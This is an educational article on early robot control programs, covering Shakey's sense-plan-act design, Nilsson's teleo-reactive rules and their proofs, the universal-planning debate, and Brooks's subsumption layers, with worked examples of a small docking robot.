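# Early robot control programs, from teleo-reactive rules to evolved code

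## What a robot control program is and what was claimed for it

A robot control program is the software that turns what a robot senses into what it does. From the mid-1980s until deep learning took over much of the field, engineers wrote most of these programs by hand, and search procedures assembled a few from parts that people had chosen. Their makers claimed that people could read and change the programs, that the programs kept a robot going in a messy world, and that it was sometimes possible to prove a program would do its job. Researchers who train robots with neural networks have since used the same claims to argue for writing what a robot learns as a program.

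### A small robot and its controller

Picture a robot with two driven wheels, a range finder on its front, and some means of measuring where it is and which way it points. Its job is to cross a room to a charging dock. A sensor reading is whatever one of these devices delivers at a given moment: 1.2 metres to the nearest thing ahead, or a heading of 40 degrees. An action is a command to the motors, such as both wheels forward, or one forward and one back so that the robot turns on the spot. The controller, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, is the rule that takes in the readings and gives out an action. A complete one can be very short. Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, published a three-line controller in 1994 for driving to any chosen spot, and for the dock it comes to this:

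1. If the robot's position equals the dock's position, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, if its heading equals the direction of the dock, drive forward.
3. Otherwise, turn left.

The computer goes through the list many times a second and carries out the first line that applies. Each action moves the robot, which changes the readings, and the new readings determine the next action. Engineers call this loop feedback. If a wheel slips halfway through a turn, the next heading reading still shows the dock off to one side, so line 3 keeps the robot turning.

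Those lines store nothing from one moment to the next. The program computes a = f(o), where o is the sensor readings and a is the action. A controller with stored state also keeps a value m and updates it at each step, computing (a, new m) = f(o, m). Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* gives a good reason to store a little state. A sonar pulse can glance off a smooth wall and never return, so the wall disappears from the readings and a robot without memory drives into it. A robot that stored the wall's presence a second earlier can still avoid it. Roboticists call a controller reactive when it works from current readings, with little stored state and no plan made in advance.

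### Shakey and the sense-plan-act design

Until about 1985 most researchers built robot control programs around stored state. In Gat's description, a sensing system turns raw data into a model of the world, a planner uses the model and a goal to work out a series of steps, and an execution system carries out the steps. This approach is called sense-plan-act. Its showpiece was Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran from 1966 to 1972.

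Shakey carried a television camera, a range finder and whisker-like touch sensors, and exchanged data by radio with a large computer. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's internal reports. The world model was a list of statements in formal logic, such as inroom(o1, r2) for "object 1 is in room 2", and one set of experiments began with 170 of them. The planner, STRIPS, stored what must be true before each action and which statements the action would add to the model or delete from it. It searched for a sequence of preprogrammed actions that would make the goal true (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972). To block a certain doorway with box 2, STRIPS produced a plan of five actions: go to a door, go through it, go to a second door, go through that, and push the box into place.

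As the robot carried out the five steps, PLANEX, the program in charge of execution, rechecked the whole plan after every action, so it could repeat a step or skip one. In the same experiment, the team put a box in front of the second door while the plan was under way. A vision routine located the box and added it to the model, and PLANEX fitted the same general plan to a route through another room. Fikes (1971) had devoted a paper to checking plans during execution, *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, while the project was still running. Lower-level routines, such as going through a doorway, were tables of conditions and actions, which the computer scanned from the top for the first row whose condition was true. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, trace a direct line from those tables to Nilsson's rules of the 1990s.

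The robots' speed and the rooms they worked in were both problems. Rodney Brooks of MIT became the best-known critic of the design. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, he estimated that such robots took one to five minutes or more for each pass through the cycle. The Cart, a camera-guided rover at Stanford, was slower still. Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, reported that it needed 10 to 15 minutes of picture-taking and computing for each lurch forward, and so covered 3 to 5 metres an hour. At that pace the sun moves appreciably during a run, and according to Brooks, in *Intelligence Without Reason*, the moving shadows disrupted the Cart's estimate of its position and made it fail.

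Brooks also argued that Shakey worked only because its makers had carefully engineered its surroundings. He was promoting a rival design, but SRI's own reports support him on this point. The team painted the blocks red, grey or white so that both the camera and the range finder could detect them, chose floor tiles without visible markings, put dark moulding along the base of the walls, and used overhead lights that almost eliminated shadows. They described their first step towards vision in the real world as "very small indeed".

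Gat identifies two problems with planning, and the dock robot can illustrate both. Suppose it plans to turn 30 degrees, drive 3 metres and stop. If somebody moves the dock while the robot is planning, the plan is out of date before the robot moves. If the dock stays put but a wheel slips, the robot might turn only 25 degrees. Driving 3 metres then leaves it about 26 centimetres off target, and any later steps start from the wrong place. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", after the person who has to chase the robot to reach its stop button. In both cases, the stored state no longer matches the world. Checks like PLANEX's reduce the mismatch, but they depend on the accuracy of the model, which is often minutes out of date if it takes minutes to refresh.

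### Programs and neural networks

A controller can also be a neural network, which multiplies the sensor readings by many numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through simple functions. It usually repeats these steps several times, and the last sums determine the action. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) distinguish networks from programmatic policies by what the search can choose. Training finds the weights for a network architecture fixed by the designer, while the search for a programmatic policy finds a program in a small programming language that the designer has fixed.

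The boundary between programs and networks is less sharp than it sounds, because anyone can write out a network as lines of arithmetic. Advocates of programs have in mind a short text whose terms, such as "facing the dock", mean something to the reader.

### Four claims that come apart

The literature on control programs tends to conflate four claims. Interpretability means that a person can understand the program. Robustness means that it keeps working under noise, faults and disturbance, and generalization means that it works in situations unlike those of its design or training. Correctness means that it meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. In his 1994 article, Nilsson describes his programs as intuitive, easy to write and robust. He also claims that programs satisfying certain conditions always reach their goal when sensing and execution are free of error. *A Survey of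 Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits a 2019 method with policies that are "interpretable, verifiable and generalisable".

The three lines for the dock are enough to show how these differ. A small proof of correctness assumes exact sensor readings, motors that carry out commands exactly, and an empty floor. If the robot turns at 90 degrees a second, it faces the dock within four seconds. If it then drives at 0.2 metres a second from 3 metres away, it arrives 15 seconds later, so it reaches the dock in at most 19 seconds.

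If the compass reading jitters by a degree or two, the two numbers compared in line 2 are almost never equal, so the robot turns on the spot until its battery is flat. The program is still readable and its proof is still valid, but the proof no longer applies because Nilsson, who meant the program as an illustration, assumed a reliable navigational aid. Changing "equals" to "is within five degrees of" makes the robot robust to this fault, but the program still does not generalize. In a room with a low wall between the robot and the dock, the robot drives up to the wall and stays there with its wheels spinning. A large network trained in many rooms with noisy sensors might handle both the jitter and the wall, but nobody could tell from its weights why it went left.

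Brooks's *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) uses "robust" broadly, to mean that a robot copes when some of its sensors fail, keeps "some modicum of sensible behavior" when its surroundings change drastically, and ideally continues to work despite faults in its processors. The second requirement is closer to generalization than to tolerance of noise.

Proofs also have limits. At SRI, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling generated provably correct programs for a robot named Flakey, but Brooks remarked that the method might work only as far as their models of the sensors and motors were valid. The choice of specification matters as much, since a robot that never moves satisfies "never touch anything". In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies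 a major barrier to their use. They also distinguish guarantees about a single step from guarantees about many steps. A proof that each step is safe need not show that the robot ever reaches its destination.

### What it means to understand a controller

Interpretability needs to be divided further. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) criticizes the common practice of treating it as one property. It follows Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) in distinguishing between understanding a whole model, its separate parts, and the algorithm that trained it. For a robot, it is more useful to ask whether the reader is trying to trace one decision, predict a whole run, or edit the program safely.

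Tracing how a program chooses one action is the easiest task. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) includes a controller for a standard toy problem, in which a car is too weak to climb out of a valley without rocking back and forth. The controller computes a sum for each of three actions from the car's position and velocity, then takes the action with the largest sum. At position −0.5 and velocity 0.03, the sums for pushing left, coasting and pushing right are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so the car pushes right. Anyone with a calculator can work this out in a minute, but the result doesn't show whether the car gets out of the valley. Kohler and colleagues distinguish the work of computing one action from the work of reading the whole policy, because a person who follows one branch of a decision tree can skip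 the others.

Many claims that a program is readable rest only on people being able to trace its steps. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) calls programs that choose scheduling rules more interpretable than networks because users can step through a few conditions and follow the branch, but it leaves studies with human readers to future work. *ReShap* (2026) includes such a study, which also tests tracing, since participants see a state from an Atari game together with the policy and work out the action.

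To predict what a robot will do, a reader has to know its surroundings as well as its program. Brooks's first design principle in 1986 was that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment. This was a reason to keep robot programs simple, but it also means that a simple program's behaviour can be hard to predict. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) comes closer to measuring how well people can make such predictions. Its participants learned the policies of simulated robots, including a taxi on a four-by-three grid, and then predicted what the robots would do in unfamiliar environments. However, the study tested a teaching method, so it does not show how well people can predict behaviour from a program's text.

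Editing such a program is harder than it looks, because lines that each read well can fail together. Suppose the owner of the dock robot wants it to stop hitting chairs, and inserts a line between the first and the second: if anything is within 20 centimetres ahead, turn left. The robot drives only when it faces the dock. If a chair stands in the way, the new line turns the robot left, and the last line keeps it turning left until it faces the dock and the chair again, so it spins for ever. It does the same in an empty room, 20 centimetres short of the dock, because the range finder registers the dock as an obstacle. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokio (2026) run the policy again after every simplification and keep the change only if the result is no worse than before, according to a statistical test.

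### Dates and positions

- **1966–1972:** SRI builds and runs Shakey.
- **1975:** Ebrahim Mamdani and Seto Assilian, in London, publish a steam-engine controller made of fuzzy rules.
- **1980:** Moravec's thesis reports the Cart's 3 to 5 metres an hour.
- **1985–1986:** Brooks's *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985) comes out as an MIT memo, and the following March as a journal article.
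- **About 1991:** Three groups, by Gat's account, arrive more or less independently at a compromise, with a reactive layer, a slow planner and a sequencer between them.
- **1992:** John Koza publishes the book *Genetic Programming*.
- **1994:** Nilsson publishes his teleo-reactive programs.
- **2004–2007:** DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, holds three contests for driverless vehicles.
- **2018:** Abhinav Verma and colleagues publish a method that searches for a short program to imitate a neural network at the wheel of a simulated racing car.

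Nilsson thought that rules listed in order of priority and worked back from a goal were easy to write and gave constant feedback. Brooks wanted no central world model, only simple layers of behaviour, each working before the next was added. Koza and later researchers used an evolutionary search to write the programs, and chose only the parts it could use and how programs were scored. Fuzzy control let an expert state rules in words such as "near", which can be true to a degree. The DARPA teams returned to maps and planning on much faster computers, and relied on engineering and long testing. Today's advocates of programmatic policies expect programs found by search to be readable and to work in new situations, though Rajabpour and colleagues attribute much of the programs' advantage in new situations to simpler inputs and more cautious driving.

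## Teleo-reactive programs: ordered rules that lead back from a goal

The three-line controller for the dock is a teleo-reactive program, or T-R program. Nilsson invented the form because he thought ordinary programming suited robots badly. In most languages, when one routine calls another, the first stops and waits for the second to finish. If the second runs into something its programmer did not foresee, the first can regain control only through an interrupt written for the purpose. Control engineers rarely have this trouble, because they think of a controller as an electrical circuit, which responds to its inputs continuously. Nilsson wanted programs that responded like circuits but kept the conveniences of programming, such as parameters, subroutines and recursion. "Teleo" refers to the program's goal, and "reactive" to its constant response to changes around the robot.

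### Actions that last as long as their conditions

In its simplest form, a T-R program is a list of rules, K₁ → a₁ down to Kₘ → aₘ. Each K is a condition on the sensor readings or on a stored model of the world, and each a is an action. As in the dock program, the program runs the action paired with the first true condition.

Older rule-based systems in artificial intelligence worked in much the same way, but their actions were discrete, like "move forward one metre", which ends once the robot has covered that distance. Nilsson's "move" is durative, meaning that the robot drives at a steady speed for as long as the condition beside "move" is the first true one in the list, and does something else as soon as that changes.

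An action can also be another T-R program, so programs can call each other or themselves. The computer keeps evaluating the conditions at every level, so a change at the top can stop the programs below it without interrupt code. Nilsson called this "circuit semantics". Running a program builds, at least in concept, a circuit in which every condition is a continuously updated signal and the highest true condition switches on its action.

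Nilsson simulated such a circuit on computers by breaking each durative action into very short steps and evaluating the whole list again after each one. The simulation is good only if the computer evaluates the list much faster than the robot's surroundings change, and he recommended T-R programs only where that holds.

### Working back from the goal

A programmer writes the list of rules from the top. The first rule's condition is the goal, and its action is to do nothing. The second rule pairs an action that would achieve the goal with the condition under which that action would work. The third rule's action would bring about the second rule's condition, and so on down the list.

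In one of Nilsson's examples, a simulated robot grabs a bar. The rules, read from the bottom up, make the robot turn until it faces a spot squarely in front of the bar, drive there, turn to face the bar, drive up to it and grab it. If another robot drags the bar away halfway through, a lower rule becomes the first one whose condition is true, and the approach starts again from there. If the bar ends up within reach, the robot skips straight to grabbing it.

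Nilsson gave exact definitions of what makes such a list sound:

- **Regression:** the regression of a condition K through an action a is the weakest condition under which carrying on with a will, in the normal course of events, eventually make K true. "Weakest" means that it leaves out no situation in which the action would work.
- **Regression property:** a list has it if every condition Kᵢ below the first is the regression, through its own action aᵢ, of some condition Kⱼ higher up (j < i).
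- **Completeness:** a list is complete if "K₁ or K₂ or … or Kₘ" is true in every possible situation, so that some rule always applies. Making the last condition simply "true" is enough.
- **Universality:** a list is universal if it is complete and has the regression property.

The dock robot's program went wrong when its owner added a line to stop it hitting chairs, because the edited list lacks the regression property. The new second line turned the robot left whenever something stood close ahead. The only condition above it was "at the dock", and turning left does not bring a robot to a dock. The original list has the property in an empty room but loses it if somebody builds a low wall across the way, because driving forward no longer leads to the dock. Whether a program is universal therefore depends on the room as well as on its rules.

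A condition can also be too strict. Suppose the second line allows driving only when the robot faces the dock and is more than a metre from it. Once the robot reaches the one-metre mark, the condition becomes false and the robot starts to spin. Nilsson warned programmers about conditions that the action makes false too early.

### Driving to a point in ten-degree steps

Nilsson's general version of the dock program takes the destination as a parameter, loc:

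```
goto(loc)
  position = loc                     → do nothing
  heading = course(position, loc)    → move
  true                               → rotate
```

Here, "course" means the direction from the robot to the destination. Suppose the robot is at (0, 0), facing along the x axis, and the destination is at (3, 4). The destination is 5 metres away, and the course is the angle whose tangent is 4/3, or about 53.1 degrees. The robot is neither at the destination nor facing it, so it rotates to the left.

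Suppose the robot turns 10 degrees between evaluations of the list. Its headings are 10, 20, 30 and so on, always multiples of 10, so none ever equals 53.1. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Action Models for Reactive Autonomous Agents* (1996), Nilsson's student Scott Benson described two remedies that had both worked. The programmer can loosen the condition until at least one sampled heading must satisfy it, or make the robot slow down as it nears the right heading. Benson added that a loosened condition is occasionally so weak that the action no longer suits the situation.

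Choosing the tolerance takes some care. With 10-degree steps, 5 degrees on either side is the smallest tolerance that the robot cannot skip past in one step. With this tolerance, the robot stops turning at 50 degrees and drives. Because it is aimed slightly to the right of the destination, the direction to the destination shifts left as it approaches, and after about 1.9 metres the error passes 5 degrees. One more step turns the robot to 60 degrees, almost 5 degrees too far left. After a little more driving it is outside the tolerance again, and since "rotate" only turns left, it needs 35 steps to come round to 50. The cycle then repeats, which engineers call hunting. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, the robot drives about 3.4 metres at a heading of 50, turns once to 60, and is pointing almost exactly at the destination, 1.6 metres away. In the bar example, Nilsson assumed that the conditions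 had some hysteresis to dampen hunting, meaning that a condition, once true, takes a larger error to become false. The first line of goto also needs a tolerance, or the robot will drive straight over its destination.

### Dropping a subgoal

The goto program ignores obstacles. Nilsson's next program, amble, calls goto and also calls itself:

```
amble(loc)
  position = loc               → do nothing
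  clear-path(position, loc)    → goto(loc)
  true                         → amble(new-point(position, loc))
```

Clear-path is true when nothing stands between two places, and new-point returns a spot to one side of whatever is in the way. If a cabinet stands between the robot at (0, 0) and its destination at (3, 4), the third line applies, and amble calls a second copy of itself with the spot from new-point, say (0, 3), as the destination. The path to (0, 3) is clear, so the second copy calls goto, and the robot turns to 90 degrees and sets off.

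When the robot has reached (0, 2), somebody wheels the cabinet away. The second line of the original program is now the first whose condition is true, and its action is to go to (3, 4). The second copy of amble and the goto it called both stop running. The robot turns to a course of about 34 degrees and drives to its destination without visiting (0, 3). An ordinary subroutine would have taken it the last metre to (0, 3) before returning. The robot would also drop the subgoal if the cabinet stayed in place and it got far enough round to have a clear path.

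The program is short partly because it leaves the difficult computation to clear-path and new-point. Nilsson assumed that the robot's perceptual system could compute both continuously. He acknowledged that amble was meant to illustrate recursion and did not necessarily find short paths.

### Trials in Botworld and in a corridor

Nilsson's group tested T-R programs in Botworld, a simulated two-dimensional world in which robots join bars into triangles and other structures. A robot did nothing while its structure was intact and went back to work if something broke it. If another robot had done part of the job, the first robot carried on from there. The robot checked the rules' conditions against a model it built from past and present sensor readings, so these programs were less purely reactive than the dock controller. Nilsson warned that rules that also changed the model directly could make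 the robot unstable, just as feedback can make any circuit unstable.

The group ran its physical trials on a Nomadic 100, a mobile robot with one ring of 16 infrared sensors and another of 16 sonar sensors. A Macintosh controlled it by radio. The group wrote programs for following walls and corridors, debugged them in the manufacturer's simulator, and needed "very few changes" to run them on the robot. According to Nilsson, the robot kept going despite occasional extreme errors in its range readings, people walking in the hallways, and deliberate attempts to confuse it.

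Nilsson's trials show that T-R programs can run a real robot in an office building. He gave no success rates, number of runs or comparison with another kind of controller, so the trials don't show how often the programs failed or whether an ordinary program would have failed more often. He claimed that the programs were intuitive and easy to write but did not test this on programmers. He did mention that their robustness could hide bugs.

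Nilsson considered the amount of computing to be the major limitation of T-R programs. A T-R program keeps checking conditions that are irrelevant to the situation or whose values a programmer could have predicted. Nilsson described this as trading computing time for ease of programming, and he expected the trade to be worthwhile mainly in the middle level of a robot's control system, between the motor controllers and the planner.

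Benson later found a way to avoid most of this computation. The computer stores which rule was active and checks only that rule and the one it is meant to lead to, while a separate process checks the other higher rules a few at a time. The time for each decision then hardly depends on the length of the program, but the robot may be slow to detect a lucky shortcut or to recover when an action fails.

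### Ginsberg's objection to universal plans

T-R programs belong to a family of ideas that had already drawn criticism. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed giving a robot a "universal plan" that specifies the right action for every situation it might meet. Two years later Matthew Ginsberg of Stanford argued in *Universal Planning* that such plans would be impossibly large. He defined a universal plan as any function from the set of possible situations to the set of basic actions, and counted the possible functions.

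With n sensors that each read yes or no, there are 2ⁿ situations. Even if a plan only specifies whether to act in each situation, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different plans. Five sensors allow more than 4 billion plans. The number of different circuits that an engineer can build from g logic gates grows far more slowly, roughly as g raised to a multiple of g. For every plan to have its own circuit, g has to be on the order of 2ⁿ. The Nomadic robot had 32 range sensors. If each reported only "near" or "far", there would be about 4.3 billion situations, and a typical universal plan would need a circuit of comparable size.

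Ginsberg also criticized Nilsson's earlier work. In 1988, Nilsson had solved the problem of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", starting from any of more than 9! (362,880) arrangements, but only by assuming special sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move next. Ginsberg remarked that success was hardly surprising with such sensors. He accepted preparing for likely events, but objected that a robot with only prepared responses cannot think of something new. For example, if a baby keeps moving the first block while a person fetches the second, the person might carry both at once or shut the baby in the bathroom.

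David Chapman of MIT replied in the same issue of *AI Magazine* with *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989). He pointed out that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions, and would equally prove that vision is impossible because an image has so many pixels. Real tasks have structure that a designer can exploit.

To make the point, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of lettered blocks. It uses 152 logic gates and a few movable markers that keep track of places in the image. One marker moves up the stack to be copied, another finds a block with the same letter, and a third finds the top of whatever is piled on that block, so that the robot can clear the pile onto the table. Blockhead doesn't have to identify the blocks in the pile, so it doesn't have to distinguish most of the possible arrangements. Chapman showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about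 10⁵⁶ arrangements. He admitted that he had faked part of the vision by having the program read the blocks' positions directly from the simulator's data. The markers were more general than Nilsson's special sensors, although Blockhead did rely on reading letters.

Nilsson himself answered in 1994 that a T-R program fills in its parameters at run time. The goto program has three lines whatever the destination, while a table prepared in advance would need entries for every destination. The computer builds only the circuitry for the destination it has been given. In *Teleo-Reactive Programs and the Triple-Tower Architecture*, Nilsson (2001) returned to the blocks with a set of T-R programs that build any single stack without search, in time that grows only polynomially (as a fixed power of the stack's height). This time he assumed no special sensors; the robot sensed only which block was on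 which and what its hand was holding, and used written rules to work out from this whether part of the stack was already in order.

In 1996, Peter Jonsson and Christer Bäckström of Linköping University addressed the dispute formally in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*. They proved that, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, some planning problems have no universal plan that is small, fast and certain to reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. "Small" and "fast" mean that size and running time grow polynomially with the size of the problem. Dropping either requirement makes the task easy, because the robot can then carry an enormous table or run a slow planner before every step. They noted that the result still holds if variables are added to the plan, as Schoppers had proposed by then, and the same must be true of Nilsson's parameters.

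Ginsberg was therefore right that no compact set of reactive rules can replace planning in general, but this limit has little bearing on stacking blocks or crossing a room, as Chapman and Nilsson correctly argued. A short program can do those tasks if somebody finds the right things for its conditions to test.

### Learning the rules

A computer might be able to learn a T-R program from examples. Nilsson noticed that such a program closely resembles a decision list, an ordered series of conditions, each paired with an answer of true or false. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, had proved that a computer can learn these lists efficiently from examples if each condition combines at most k yes-or-no features. The computer looks for a condition whose matching examples all have the same answer, makes it the next rule, discards those examples and repeats. Limiting k keeps the search small.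 With 32 features and k = 2, there are only 2,049 possible conditions, although the features can describe 4.3 billion different situations.

A robot needs to choose among more than two actions, but Nilsson observed that several lists together can specify one. Two lists, each giving one binary digit, can encode four actions. The guarantee still depends on examples that are labelled with the right action and drawn from the situations the robot will meet. A robot whose rules are slightly wrong can drift into situations for which it has no examples.

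Nilsson also showed how to draw a T-R program as a neural network. One layer of units tests the conditions, a second suppresses all but the highest true one, and a third switches on the matching action. He wanted to borrow the learning methods of neural networks. The drawing also shows that a controller can be both a program and a network, as long as each unit stands for a condition that somebody could name.

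Benson instead had the computer learn what its actions do. His system, TRAIL, observed a teacher and its own attempts, and learned the conditions under which each action had a given effect. A planner then worked backwards from the goal through these action models to produce a T-R tree, a branching version of the rule list with more than one way to reach a condition. When the planner could not complete a plan, TRAIL called the teacher. Benson measured success by how often TRAIL managed without the teacher's help.

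He tested TRAIL only in simulation. In 43 runs of 60 bar-grabbing tasks in Botworld, the success rate levelled off at about 94 per cent. Most of the remaining trouble came from backing away from a bar. TRAIL had learned that this gets the robot to the right distance, but not that doing it at an angle spoils the robot's alignment. In an office delivery task, over 50 runs of 50 tasks, TRAIL did not become fully independent because it generalized too cautiously. After making three copies of one document and six of another, it treated making eight as impossible.

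Learning was harder in a flight simulator. The teacher levelled off by reducing the throttle, raising the flaps and then switching on an automatic controller. The climb rate usually reached zero before the last step, so TRAIL learned that reducing the throttle was a way to achieve level flight. Its plans based on this often worked but were fragile. Benson could see the mistake in the action model, and anyone who knows aircraft would recognize it as dangerous. Nilsson's claim that T-R programs suit automatic planning and learning therefore has some support, though mostly from worlds with convenient, ready-made features. Other researchers later used evolutionary search to produce T-R programs.

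### Later versions

Keith Clark and Peter Robinson turned T-R programs into a fuller programming language, TeleoR. In *Concurrent Task Programming of Robotic Agents in TeleoR*, they added type declarations, which let the compiler check before a run that every command to the robot will be complete and of the right kind. They also changed how long an action lasts.

Under Nilsson's rules, a program is always ready to switch actions, which causes problems when an action has to be finished. For example, if a robot arm has to clear the top of block 1, which has block 2 on it, block 1 is clear as soon as the arm lifts block 2, so the program moves on while the arm is still holding block 2. TeleoR lets the programmer add an "until" condition that keeps the clearing action going until the arm has put the block down.

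Another addition allows several tasks to share equipment. A task must reserve every arm and table it needs before it starts a protected stretch of work, which prevents two tasks from each waiting for the other's arm. Clark and Robinson used this to have a two-armed Baxter robot build several towers of real blocks at once while a person helped or interfered. The program moved on when the person put the right block in place, and fetched a block again when the person took it away. They also describe a bottle-finding program that will make a robot chase a retreating bottle until the robot's battery runs out. As in Ginsberg's example of the baby, the rules don't record that the same approach has already failed repeatedly.

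In robotics today, reactive rules more often take the form of behavior trees, in which a signal sent down from the root many times a second selects the branch to run. Colledanchise and Ögren, in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), proved that these trees can express anything that a T-R program can. Ordinary behavior trees can report success, failure or "still running". *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (2020) treats T-R programs as equivalent to a simpler class of trees that can report only one result besides "still running".

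A recent experiment offers some evidence on how easy reactive rules are to write, although the programmer was a language model. In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026) asked a coding agent to make a Pepper humanoid robot greet visitors and guard a spot. The agent had to use Playful, a reactive language in which priorities settle conflicts and the order of the rules does not matter. The agent's programs worked at the first attempt, but without guidance it put about half of the decision logic in Python routines underneath the rules, where someone reading the rules would not see it. After an expert added a page of design guidelines, the rules held four times as much of the logic as the Python did. With the guidelines, the agent took 61 per cent of the Python code for the second behaviour from the first, compared with 15 per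 cent without them.

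## Subsumption: layers of simple behaviours without a central model

The owner of the dock robot broke a working program by inserting one line. Eight years before Nilsson published his ordered lists, Brooks had proposed subsumption, a way to give a robot new abilities without changing its existing program. A subsumption controller consists of layers that all run at once, and a higher layer takes control by overriding signals inside the layers below it.

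### Dividing the controller by behaviour

The sense-plan-act design divides a controller by function, into a chain of stages from sensors to motors. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks pointed out that such a robot cannot run until every stage exists, and that a change to one stage often forces changes to its neighbours. He instead divided the controller by what an observer would see the robot do. At level 0 it avoids touching anything. At level 1 it also wanders, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. He had not yet built the five higher levels, which would progress from mapping through planning to reasoning about how other objects behave.

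The builder first writes a complete controller for level 0, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it again. Level 1 is a separate set of parts that can read data from inside level 0 and replace it with its own data. Level 0 keeps running as before and contains no reference to level 1. The builder adds level 2 in the same way. The robot therefore works from an early stage, and anyone testing a new layer can rely on the older ones.

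### Small machines joined by wires

Each layer is a network of modules, and each module is a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states. Brooks never needed more than 16 states for a module. In any state, a module sends a message, stores a value, tests a condition to choose the next state, or waits for a message or a timer. The modules share no memory and run at their own pace. They communicate only by sending messages along fixed connections, which Brooks called wires.

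Every input has a buffer that holds one message. A new message overwrites the old one even if the module has not read it, and the sender receives no acknowledgement. Messages were lost "quite often" in 1986, and Brooks later wrote that a module might well send ten messages for every one the receiver examined. Losing messages does little harm when they are sensor readings, because the receiver always has the newest, but a program that depended on receiving every instruction in order would fail.

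Higher layers override lower ones through suppression and inhibition. Suppression replaces a module's usual input with a message from the higher layer and blocks the usual source for a set time. Inhibition blocks a module's output for a set time without replacing it. The programmer chooses this time, called the time constant, separately for each connection.

### Level 0: keeping clear of obstacles

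Brooks's robot, later named Allen, was a cylinder about 43 centimetres across and 76 centimetres tall, with a ring of 12 sonar sensors. Most of its program ran on a separate computer that communicated with it by radio. Level 0 has six modules:

- Sonar discards invalid readings and sends out a map of the obstacles around the robot. The map is only a snapshot, which the next set of readings replaces.
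- Collide checks the map for anything directly ahead and, if it finds something, sends a halt signal, whether or not the robot is moving.
- Feelforce treats each obstacle as if it pushed the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up the pushes.
- Runaway compares the total push with a threshold. If the push is larger, it sends a command to move in that direction.
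- Turn rotates the robot on the spot and then passes the command to Forward. It ignores new commands until the whole movement is over.
- Forward drives the robot, and stops it if a halt signal arrives.

With these modules alone, the robot finds a large empty space and stays there until something approaches, then moves away.

### Level 1: a heading meets an obstacle

Level 1 adds two modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander sends out a random heading about every ten seconds. Avoid treats this heading as a pull on the robot and adds it to the push from Feelforce. If the sum is large enough, Avoid sends it as a command to Turn, where it suppresses any command from Runaway.

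Brooks did not publish the constants in his force calculation, so this example assumes that an obstacle d metres away pushes with a force of 1/d² and that a heading pulls with a force of 2. Runaway responds to pushes above 3, and Avoid to sums above 1. These thresholds come from the 1985 version of *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, but the units are invented. Wander has just chosen straight ahead, and a chair is 30 degrees to the right of that line.

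If the chair is 1 metre away, it pushes with a force of 1. The push points directly away from the chair, so 0.87 of it acts backwards and 0.5 acts to the left. Adding the forward pull of 2 gives 1.13 forwards and 0.5 to the left, a total force of 1.24 pointing 24 degrees to the left. Avoid sends a command to turn 24 degrees left and drive. The push is too weak for Runaway to send a command.

If the chair is half a metre away, the push is 4. Runaway sends a command to turn 150 degrees left, directly away from the chair. Avoid adds the same push to the forward pull and sends a command to turn 126 degrees. When Avoid's command reaches Turn, it blocks Runaway's commands until the time constant runs out. If Runaway's command gets there first, Turn carries it out and ignores Avoid's. At 2 metres the push is 0.25 and shifts the heading by only 4 degrees.

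The robot still avoids obstacles while Avoid controls it, because Avoid uses the push that level 0 has calculated. Collide can also still stop the robot. But because Avoid adds the forces together, the push and the pull nearly cancel if the chair is straight ahead and between about 0.6 and 1 metre away. Avoid and Runaway then send nothing, and the robot stands still until Wander picks another heading.

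### Level 2: heading for a distant place

The modules of level 2 choose a destination and track progress towards it. Status reports whether the robot is moving and how far its wheels have taken it. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook inhibits Wander to keep the robot in place, and resets the modules that follow a route. Look then starts a search for a corridor of free space and rejects poor candidates. Stereo was supposed to find the corridors in images from two cameras, but Brooks had not finished it, and a sonar-based corridor finder replaced it.

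Look passes the chosen corridor to Pathplan as an angle and a distance. Pathplan sends headings to Avoid, where they suppress Wander's random ones, and Avoid bends them around obstacles as before. Integrate adds up the robot's movements since it set off, including these detours, and sends the total to Pathplan. Pathplan stops when the total is close to the planned movement. Pathplan cannot detect a slipping wheel, so the robot may stop in the wrong place.

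Integrate stores a running total, so the controller as a whole is not purely reactive. Brooks wanted to avoid a central model that every part of the controller depended on, but he did not object to a module storing what it needed for its own job.

### A few hours in a laboratory

Brooks tested the layers in a simulator and then on the physical robot, which spent "a few hours" wandering around a cluttered laboratory and a machine room. Under level 0, it ran by itself for several hours without colliding with anything. He noted that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly", and that a fast enough object or a very cluttered room might cause a collision. Two people could herd the robot through doors and between rows of disk drives.

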